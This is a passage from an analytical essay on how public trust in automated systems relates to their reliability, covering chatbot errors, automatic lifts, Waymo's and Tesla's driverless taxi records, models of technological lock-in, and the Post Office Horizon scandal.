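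Lawyers have less excuse, because a false citation can get them fined and lose their client the case, and checking one takes a minute. Yet the problem continued after the Avianca case, and by the end of 2025 a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions from many countries about filings with invented material. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who may not have known where to look up a case. Courts handle millions of cases a year, so the count is weak evidence of how often lawyers make this mistake, but it does show that some kept making it long after the danger was well known.

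Unchecked use of chatbots could do the most harm in health. Pew found that 20 per cent of American adults, more than 50 million people, get medical advice from chatbots. Many of them presumably also see a doctor, and Pew did not ask what they did with the advice. Ten per cent of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and some of them will be the same people.

The best evidence on how well chatbots help people with medical problems comes from a randomised trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford released in April 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* the following February. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what condition might be the cause and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some participants used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever they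 would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent and were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

This is one of the few studies to compare a chatbot with what people would otherwise have done, and it found no benefit from the chatbot. The models were from 2024, however, and newer ones give much better medical answers. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, while GPT-5.5 had scored 51.8 only months earlier. Better answers would only partly help the public, because much of the problem was in the conversation. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and when it suggested the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the others it listed.

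## Automatic lifts and driverless taxis: cases where acceptance may have lagged

Automatic lifts and driverless taxis are the usual examples of people being slow to accept machines that have already proved reliable. ChatGPT, by contrast, had hundreds of millions of users before OpenAI published how often it was wrong in everyday conversations. The evidence for lifts is mostly anecdotal. Driverless taxis are much better documented, and many people still rate them less safe than their records suggest.

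### Why lift operators stayed until the 1950s

In the 1850s the American mechanic Elisha Otis demonstrated a catch that stopped a lift from falling if its rope broke. By the 1890s manufacturers were selling push-button lifts that needed no operator, mainly for private houses and small apartment buildings. Interlocks kept the car still until the doors had closed. Operators nevertheless kept running the lifts in large American office buildings for another half-century.

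In popular accounts, people were slow to accept automatic lifts because they were afraid of them. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a 2015 broadcast by the American radio network NPR, the lift historian Lee E. Gray described people who stepped into a car, saw no operator and walked out again. Gray knows the period well, but the broadcast included no survey of passengers, so it is unclear whether one passenger in five reacted this way or one in a thousand. Residents of small buildings had also been operating push-button lifts themselves for decades, apparently without much trouble.

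Engineering explains more of the delay. An early push-button lift answered one call at a time and didn't respond to others until that trip was over. Suppose each trip carried one person and took 50 seconds, while an operator could collect 12 people in a round trip of two and a half minutes. The operator's lift would then carry four times as many people. Large buildings also had rows of lifts, and someone had to space them out so that they didn't all reach the lobby together.

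Manufacturers automated the operator's job in stages. Under the signal control that Otis's company introduced in 1924, operators pressed buttons and closed the doors, and the machinery slowed and stopped the lift automatically. Electronic systems that could run a whole group of lifts without operators arrived only around 1950, when the company installed one in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. The owner of a busy office building in 1900 could not have bought a suitable operatorless system, even if tenants had been willing to use it.

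Some local codes required attendants, and unions resisted their removal, though it is hard to measure how much delay this caused. But owners had a financial reason to remove them, since running ten lifts 12 hours a day, six days a week, takes 18 operators working 40 hours each. The job almost disappeared once owners had an alternative. The economist James Bessen found that, of some 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, lift operator was the only one whose later disappearance was mainly due to automation.

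Popular accounts also give a strike much of the credit for the switch to automatic lifts. In September 1945 about 15,000 lift operators, doormen and other building workers in New York stopped work for most of a week, and newspapers reported that some 1.5 million people stayed away from their jobs. The strike showed owners how much disruption operators could cause, but it is weak evidence about passengers' fears, because offices closed when their lifts had no operators and many other workers would not cross a picket line. The Dallas building opened five years later, and the new technology and rising wages could explain that timing without the strike.

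Later lifts had emergency telephones, prominent stop buttons and sometimes recorded voices, which suggests that manufacturers expected some unease, though a telephone is also useful to someone who is stuck. Andreas Bernard's cultural history *Lifted* (2014) describes older anxieties about lifts, such as the fear of being shut in with strangers, that had little to do with who was operating them.

Accident records don't settle whether public acceptance of automatic lifts lagged behind their reliability. In 1922 C. E. Oakes and J. A. Dickinson of the US Bureau of Standards analysed lift accidents and found that most deaths happened at the landing doors, where people fell into the shaft or a moving car caught them. Most of those lifts had operators, and interlocks could prevent such accidents without one. But automatic lifts also had a danger of their own. In some houses and older apartment buildings,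 a small child could slip between the outer door and the inner gate just before someone called the car. Without a comparison of deaths per trip in lifts with and without operators, the reliability of automatic lifts in 1920 or 1940 is unknown.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death. Its researchers estimate that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same places. The table shows the main types of crash with a reported injury.

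| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |
| All injury crashes, including other types | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% lower |

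Waymo has an interest in these results, but it took its crash counts from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The human benchmark involves more judgement. Waymo raised the human injury figures because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

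Location matters more, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. For the San Francisco area this gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the area accounts for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers in the whole comparison. An independent study by IIHS, which averaged over the entire urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, put the human rate there at 1.27. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about half of even that lower figure, so Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used.

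For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger dealt with reporting differently. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and set aside the 78 per cent they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. Up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one, but that figure is based on two crashes.

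Other drivers cause many of the collisions that remain. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the Waymo 13 times, and the Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, which exaggerates the reduction in injuries because there were fewer people to injure. It cannot explain the 82 per cent fall in crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too.

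The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so beating it is a modest standard. A comparison with professional taxi drivers would be more useful to passengers, but Waymo says no public data give their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Neither comparison includes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

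### What the miles can establish about deaths

Waymo's cars have covered almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 would be needed to show that driverless cars have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers, but that target assumes no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count the crash, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

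Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, but its count of serious crashes implies at most three fatal ones, unless police reports it couldn't obtain would add more. With one, two or three failures instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8.

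| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate the record is compatible with, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes or only one, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that they have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. With two or three, their rate could still be as high as that of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result on deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since similar crashes cause both, but this is an inference.

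The crash count will also keep rising for reasons that have little to do with the software. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Such crashes will make up a good part of any complete total as the fleet grows.

### School buses and other failures without a crash

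American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report that a Waymo in Atlanta had failed to stay stopped for one. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. By the time of the recall, all the affected cars had the corrected software.

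On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers illegally passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt. The remote worker made the immediate mistake, but Waymo designed the system that relied on the answer.

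In November 2026 the regulator began to review whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) lists other incidents, including at least 13 drives into closed construction zones within five weeks and cars that stopped on railway tracks. In San Antonio in April, an empty car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway.

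Most of these events caused no crash, so they have little effect on the safety figures. They matter because every car runs much the same software, so an error that a human driver would make once, such as misreading a flooded road, can occur in thousands of cars on the same afternoon. Crash rates from the past few years are weak evidence of how the fleet will handle a situation it has rarely met. In January 2026 a Waymo also hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

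### What riders and non-riders think

In the American Automobile Association's 2025 survey, about six in ten drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13 per cent said they would trust one, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports that attitudes have since warmed, but that many people are not ready to hand over control completely. A June 2026 poll of Texans found support for the vehicles and demand for stronger safety standards (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

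Britons are warier still. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73 per cent were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in the study. In The Harris Poll UK's *We’ll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them*, 49 per cent thought driverless taxis would be less safe than ordinary ones and 28 per cent thought they would be safer. Even so, 40 per cent would consider taking one in a city, which suggests some people will use the taxis before they trust them, as many chatbot users do.

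In a 2025 study by the market research firm J.D. Power, about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a driverless taxi were comfortable with fully automated vehicles, compared with about a fifth of those who had not. Much of that gap probably existed before the first ride, since nervous people are less likely to book a driverless taxi. Polls of a whole city avoid this problem. GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that support for driverless taxis among the city's voters rose from under half in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025, as the taxis became a common sight. GrowSF itself supports the taxis, which is a reason for some caution, but its result fits the laboratory finding that trust rises as people see a machine succeed.

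*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most doubted the cars were safe. But low use may reflect limited availability as much as reluctance, because Waymo had only about 3,000 vehicles across all its cities early that year and its service covers only part of the county. Where the taxis are available, people pay extra for them. In 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with about $16 on Uber and $14 on Lyft.

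Over 80 per cent of Waymo's driverless miles came after the end of 2024. By then its researchers had published a comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than among human drivers. Use therefore grew mostly after good evidence on ordinary crashes existed, as we would expect if acceptance followed reliability. Stated trust has lagged, mainly among people who have never ridden in a driverless taxi.

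### Tesla's Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, including whether the certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of cars at 1,000. Such an audit examines paperwork and test data, and doesn't mean that the regulator has found a fault.

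In October NHTSA also agreed to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, break the speed limit near schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as the evidence and records no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

The reliability of Tesla's robotaxi service is unknown without the number of driverless miles it has covered, which is also needed to compare it with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues had to leave every other operator out of their comparison with human drivers because only Waymo published usable figures. Tesla's own data could quickly show how its rate of ordinary crashes compares with that of human drivers. If 1,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover three million miles a month, a distance over which human drivers would have about 12 police-reported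 crashes.

People who judge all driverless taxis by one company's may trust Tesla's without evidence because of Waymo's record, or underrate Waymo's because of a Tesla video. Most of the surveys ask about driverless cars in general, so the answers can't show whether people tell the companies apart.

### Why trust can trail the record

Part of the reluctance comes from the visible loss of control. A passenger can watch the steering wheel turn with nobody holding it, whereas a loan applicant never sees a score being calculated. In The Harris Poll UK's survey, 81 per cent said that having a human driver in a taxi mattered to them, and 69 per cent wanted to know how they would reach a person if something went wrong. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames people's belief that they drive better than average. Some do, but even if a careful, sober driver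 has half as many crashes as the average one, the IIHS figures would still put Waymo's crash rate about a third lower than that driver's.

Rare accidents also strongly affect acceptance. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her along the road. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and also accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology.

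Driverless taxis are also easier to stop than chatbots or credit scores. A state can withdraw a permit overnight, and passengers can easily refuse a driverless taxi because they can call a human driver on the same phone. Doubts about the taxis can therefore hold back the whole industry, whereas a loan applicant's doubts about credit scoring would have made no difference.

Jonathan Adkins, who leads the association of American state road-safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human record. He is partly right, since delay means more deaths if the cars are safer. But caution in 2018 was reasonable, because Uber and Cruise had shown nothing like Waymo's record, and regulators' pressure on operators to report crashes later made it possible to check that record.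 The clearest case of lag is among people in Waymo's cities who still think its taxis are more likely than human drivers to injure someone.

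## Whether habit and dependence lock systems in

California could take Cruise's driverless taxis off the road within weeks because human drivers were still carrying passengers on the same streets. A system that has displaced its alternative is harder to stop. The worry is that by the time anyone understands how such a system fails, people will depend on it too much to give it up, even if adopting it was a mistake.

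Habit and dependence lock a system in only if people discover its fault late, the system has become harder to give up by then, and they keep it for that reason. A lender that keeps a flawed credit score because it still predicts better than a loan officer is making a reasonable choice and is not locked in.

### Late knowledge and gradual acceptance

David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Once the harm is clear, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He preferred technologies whose mistakes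 show up quickly and cost little to correct.

People sometimes get used to early warning signs. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster were compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12 per cent.

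People become habituated when their caution fades as a system becomes familiar. A group can share this habit and write it into its records, as the engineers Vaughan studied did. Lock-in happens when giving up a system would cost too much, and it can hold an institution even when its staff are fully aware of a fault. Telling everyone about the fault would help distinguish the two. Habituated people may then change what they do, while a locked-in institution will carry on because it can't afford to stop.

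### How an early lead can grow

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two competing technologies each become more useful as more people adopt them, as a railway gauge does when neighbouring lines share it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer one technology and half the other, and each adopter chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment.

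Suppose a train company sells tickets at staffed counters and from machines. Let d be the extra value that some passengers place on the counter, and g the value that each additional user adds to a service, perhaps because a busy counter stays open longer and busy machines get better software. If M people use the machines and C use the counters, a passenger who prefers the counter will still choose a machine when

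g(M − C) > d, or M − C > d/g.

Suppose half of passengers value the counter at £4 more per ticket than the machines, the other half value the machines at £2 more, and each user of either option adds 2p to its value. The first half switch to the machines once these are more than 200 users ahead, and the second half switch to the counter once it is more than 100 users ahead. Beyond either point, every newcomer makes the same choice, so the lead can only grow.

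*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a computer version of the model, describes his proof that one technology eventually wins all the newcomers if both become more attractive as more people use them. With these figures, this takes about 20,000 newcomers on average. If the two start level, the counter wins two times in three because its supporters hold out for longer. If everyone ends up on machines, half of passengers are £4 per ticket worse off than if everyone had used the counter and half are £2 better off, an average loss of £1. If a company closes some counters and this gives the machines a lead of 150 users, their chance of winning rises from one in three to about 83 per cent. Forced use can therefore decide the outcome even if the company later reopens the counters and lets everyone choose.

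The result depends on the benefit of having more users continuing to grow. If that benefit stops growing at £3 per ticket, passengers who value the counter at £4 will never switch, so not everyone will use the machines. If having more users brings no benefit, each newcomer follows their own taste and both services survive. The model also leaves out any company that could notice the problem and fix it.

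### Is harmful lock-in rare?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, mainly criticizes that last omission. They accept that history often shapes which technology people use. Sometimes nobody is worse off for it, as with driving on the left. Sometimes people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew, but reversing it would now cost more than it would save. They argue that a market fails only if people stay with a worse system when they could profitably move to a better one, and that this requires "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

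The train company example shows why. If 10,000 passengers each buy 50 tickets a year, a loss of £1 per ticket adds up to £500,000 a year, which is worth about £10 million today at 5 per cent interest. If restoring the counters would cost £300,000, the company or a rival could do it, charge a little more and make a profit. If it would cost £20 million, keeping the machines is the right decision, even if people miss the counters very much.

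Evidence from Liebowitz and Margolis also casts doubt on popular examples of lock-in. Early VHS tapes could hold a whole film and early Betamax tapes could not, which weakens the story that VHS beat a better video format by luck. They disputed the claim, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1985, that the QWERTY keyboard survives despite a clearly faster rival.

Margolis and Liebowitz's argument that harmful lock-in is rare is strongest when the people who lose from a bad system know that they are losing and can pay someone to replace it. A loan applicant cannot choose the lender's score, and a shopper cannot buy a different checkout for the supermarket. In *Path Dependence* (1998), Margolis and Liebowitz limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known elsewhere. Harmful lock-in is also harder to prove once a system has won. In 2007, the Federal Reserve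 found that too few lenders that did not use credit scores remained for a good comparison. The lack of proven cases is therefore only moderate evidence that harmful lock-in is rare. The case for harmful lock-in is clearest in a public institution whose users could neither choose the system nor find out about its faults.

### Horizon and the subpostmasters

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a company owned by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches under contract. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference. The branch could not keep trading until the subpostmaster settled or accepted the figure, and there was no longer a paper ledger to check it against.

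Faults in Horizon could create a shortfall. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record receiving £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, the operator pressed the key again several times, and the system recorded £32,000, leaving the branch £24,000 short on paper. Project staff had reported accounting discrepancies during trials in 1999, before most branches had the system.

Such errors could be rare and still produce many false accusations. Suppose Horizon created a serious false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000. A network of 14,000 branches, roughly its size in the mid-2000s, would have about 17 false shortfalls a year and 250 over 15 years. The share of investigated shortfalls that were false would then depend on how often subpostmasters really stole. If thefts of that size were equally rare, half the suspects would be innocent, even though 99.99 per cent of accounts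 had no false shortfall.

The Post Office could bring prosecutions itself, without the police or the public prosecutor. According to the Morning Star's report on a later government review, more than 900 subpostmasters were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. Many had signed off figures they could not explain, and pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to trial in 2010 and told the court that Horizon was at fault. Her lawyers asked for the system's error records but did not get all of them. Staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu had by then discussed a bug that affected about 60 branches, but the defence did not learn of it. Misra was pregnant when the court sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

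Convictions also made Horizon look more reliable. When the software reported a false shortfall and a court convicted the subpostmaster, the Post Office treated the case as theft rather than a software failure. In the simple model of trust set out earlier, an unnoticed failure counts as a success, but here the failures also became evidence against the next person who complained.

In 2009, Computer Weekly magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, brought others together in a campaign. Independent accountants reported faults in 2013. In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024, after a television drama had brought the story to millions of viewers,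 Parliament passed an act quashing the remaining convictions. According to a summary of the *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (Davies-Jones, 2026), officials had assessed 1,002 cases by October 2025 and identified 611 people whose convictions the act had quashed.

The High Court's judgment came 20 years after Horizon's roll-out began. The Post Office was still using Horizon in its branches when Parliament acted, though in a later version that the court had found far more reliable.

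### Why the courts trusted the computer

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors and anyone else relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Baroness Chakrabarti summarised the rule for the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year Horizon's installation began.

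The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the repeal in 1997, partly because the section did not deal with the main causes of computer error and because advances in computing made it increasingly hard to comply with (De Silva, 2024, *Law relating to computer generated evidence*). After the repeal, courts fell back on an older presumption that, without evidence to the contrary, "mechanical instruments were in order" (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). Judges had applied it to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

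A defendant can rebut the presumption, and Mason says in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for doing so is low in principle. In practice, a driver who doubts a speedometer can ask a garage to test it, but a subpostmaster needed error logs that belonged to the organisation prosecuting her, and had to know enough about the fault to ask for the right ones.

Ministers have blamed the prosecutors more than the legal presumption that computers work correctly. When the government called for evidence on it in January 2025, BCS, the professional body for computing, reported the Ministry of Justice's view that the injustices came from "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". Misra's case supports this, since the right documents could have rebutted the presumption. But if the Post Office had been required to prove that its system was sound,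 it would have found it harder to withhold those documents.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a law to remove the presumption. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that an estimated 90 per cent of criminal cases involve some computer evidence, mostly uncontroversial items such as camera footage and hospital notes. Requiring prosecutors to prove that each device worked "could quickly bring the system down", she said, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Many messages in rape and domestic abuse cases pass through foreign social media companies, which British police cannot compel to vouch for their systems. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had pointed out earlier in the debate that France, Germany and India all demand more proof than England does and their courts still function. The minister replied that these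 comparisons needed more work.

Here Collingridge's dilemma applies to the legal rule. Proving that a computer worked was a manageable burden in 1984, when few cases depended on computer evidence, but would be a huge one now. The burden of a blanket rule doesn't count against a narrow one, though. The government plans court rules that require fuller disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue in the case, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on that promise.

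Progress has been slow. The bill became law on 29 April without her clause. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June and in force since October, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged. The promised safeguards would work alongside the presumption, so it will survive even if they arrive. Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program it had supplied.

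### What makes a system hard to leave

Horizon became hard to challenge partly because it had replaced the paper accounts. A branch that had stopped writing its own ledger could not later produce one to prove that the cash was never missing. An alternative is easier to restore when it doesn't depend on past records. Supermarkets that closed staffed tills have been able to reopen them, because a new cashier can learn the job in days.

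Rules can keep a system in use after everyone has agreed to replace it. American mortgage lenders will still be able to use an old credit score six years after their regulator approved newer ones. David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting machinery. A credit score cut-off of 620 is likewise built into contracts, software and staff training, and a lender has to change all of them together. Such lock-in delays change more often than it prevents it, since whoever wrote the rule can usually set a date for ending it.

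Skills and attention can also decay. Drivers in the month-long trials watched the road less as they got used to the car steering, but this is habituation, which better monitoring might reverse. Lock-in would require people to lose the ability to do the job unaided. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of that among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, hospitals that stopped using the AI, even because it proved faulty, would for a while leave patients worse off than if they had never bought it.

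Competition can make a company release a product before it is ready. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an early advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope. A company that withdraws alone loses customers to its rivals, so companies may all stay in a market they would rather have entered later. Competition can also make a system easier to replace. Lenders moved quickly to a new credit score once they saw that some borrowers would get better terms with it. Horizon, which had no competitor inside the branches, probably lasted far longer than a product with rivals would have.

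### Repair has been more common than removal

In these cases, people have mostly repaired faulty systems while continuing to use them, rather than abandoning them. Tesla sent new software to two million cars, Waymo did the same after its cars passed school buses, and Fujitsu produced later versions of Horizon. Shops mostly kept their self-checkouts and watched them more closely. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o despite users' protests because it had another model ready. This suggests that users' attachment gives them little power to keep a system its owner wants to replace.

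Companies abandoned automated systems when the alternative still worked and the failures hurt the companies themselves. Booths still had cashiers, and Dollar General was losing its own stock. Uber and Cruise had lost the public's confidence, and human drivers could carry their passengers. The Post Office faced neither losses nor public distrust, because subpostmasters covered the shortfalls and customers rarely knew anything was wrong.

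The preference for repair is weak evidence of lock-in, because repair is often the better choice even when the system would be easy to abandon. A machine that fails in one way may still do better overall than the people it replaced, and fixing the fault keeps that advantage. Lock-in becomes plausible when the owner neither repairs the system nor lets anyone test it. Repair also doesn't help people already harmed. Later versions of Horizon were more reliable, but Misra had already served her sentence. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

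### Does wide use find the faults?

The best defence of early adoption is that wide use reveals faults that no trial could find and brings in the money to fix them. If one monthly account in 10,000 goes wrong, a single branch will meet the fault about once in 833 years, but a network of 14,000 branches will meet it more than once a month. The network's combined records would therefore show a pattern that no subpostmaster could see.

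But someone has to put the fault reports together. Subpostmasters who rang the Horizon helpline were often told that nobody else was having trouble, so each was left to suspect a mistake or a dishonest assistant. The Post Office was best placed to see the faults but had a strong reason not to look for them. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending the system, so revenue from wide use does not always go on repairs.

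Fast growth also means that a fault found late affects more people. If use doubles every d months and a fault takes t months to find and fix, the number of users grows by a factor of 2 to the power t/d in that time. OpenAI's weekly users grew eightfold between November 2023 and October 2025, or doubled about every eight months. At that pace, if a fault takes a year to find and fix, nearly three times as many people are exposed to it at the end as at the beginning. If it takes two months, the number grows by about a fifth. The defence therefore works much better for a chatbot that its maker can update in days than for one whose errors take years to surface.

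### Staged release, incident reports and a human alternative

Staged release limits this exposure by expanding a system to more users only after a smaller group has tried it. This works for common faults, but by the rule of three, a trial would need about 30,000 accounts to be reasonably sure of encountering a fault that affects one in 10,000. Producing that many accounts would take 300 branches more than eight years. That is too long to wait, so a staged release also needs a way to catch rare faults later.

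Incident reporting can do that if the reports go to someone other than the owner. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who report generally get some protection from penalties. An independent body with Horizon's helpline records could have noticed the same unexplained shortfall in several branches. Incident reporting still depends on people recognising a failure, so audits of random samples would be more useful for finding a chatbot's false answers or a lender's wrongful refusals. Like Tesla's crash reports, incident reports would also need a count of total use.

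Keeping a human alternative leaves people a way out of an automated system, and Arthur's model suggests doing it early. In the ticket example, passengers who prefer the counter would need a subsidy of £1 a ticket to stay there when the machines are 250 users ahead, and £6 when the lead is 500. If few people use the counter, the company might do more good by spending the money on better machines. An alternative is most valuable where an error can make someone lose their home or their liberty, and it has to be independent of the machine, because a member of staff who reads the same figure off the same screen adds no protection.

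A rule could have required any prosecution relying on Horizon's figures to give the defence the log of known faults, which would have been a far cheaper safeguard than a second accounting system.
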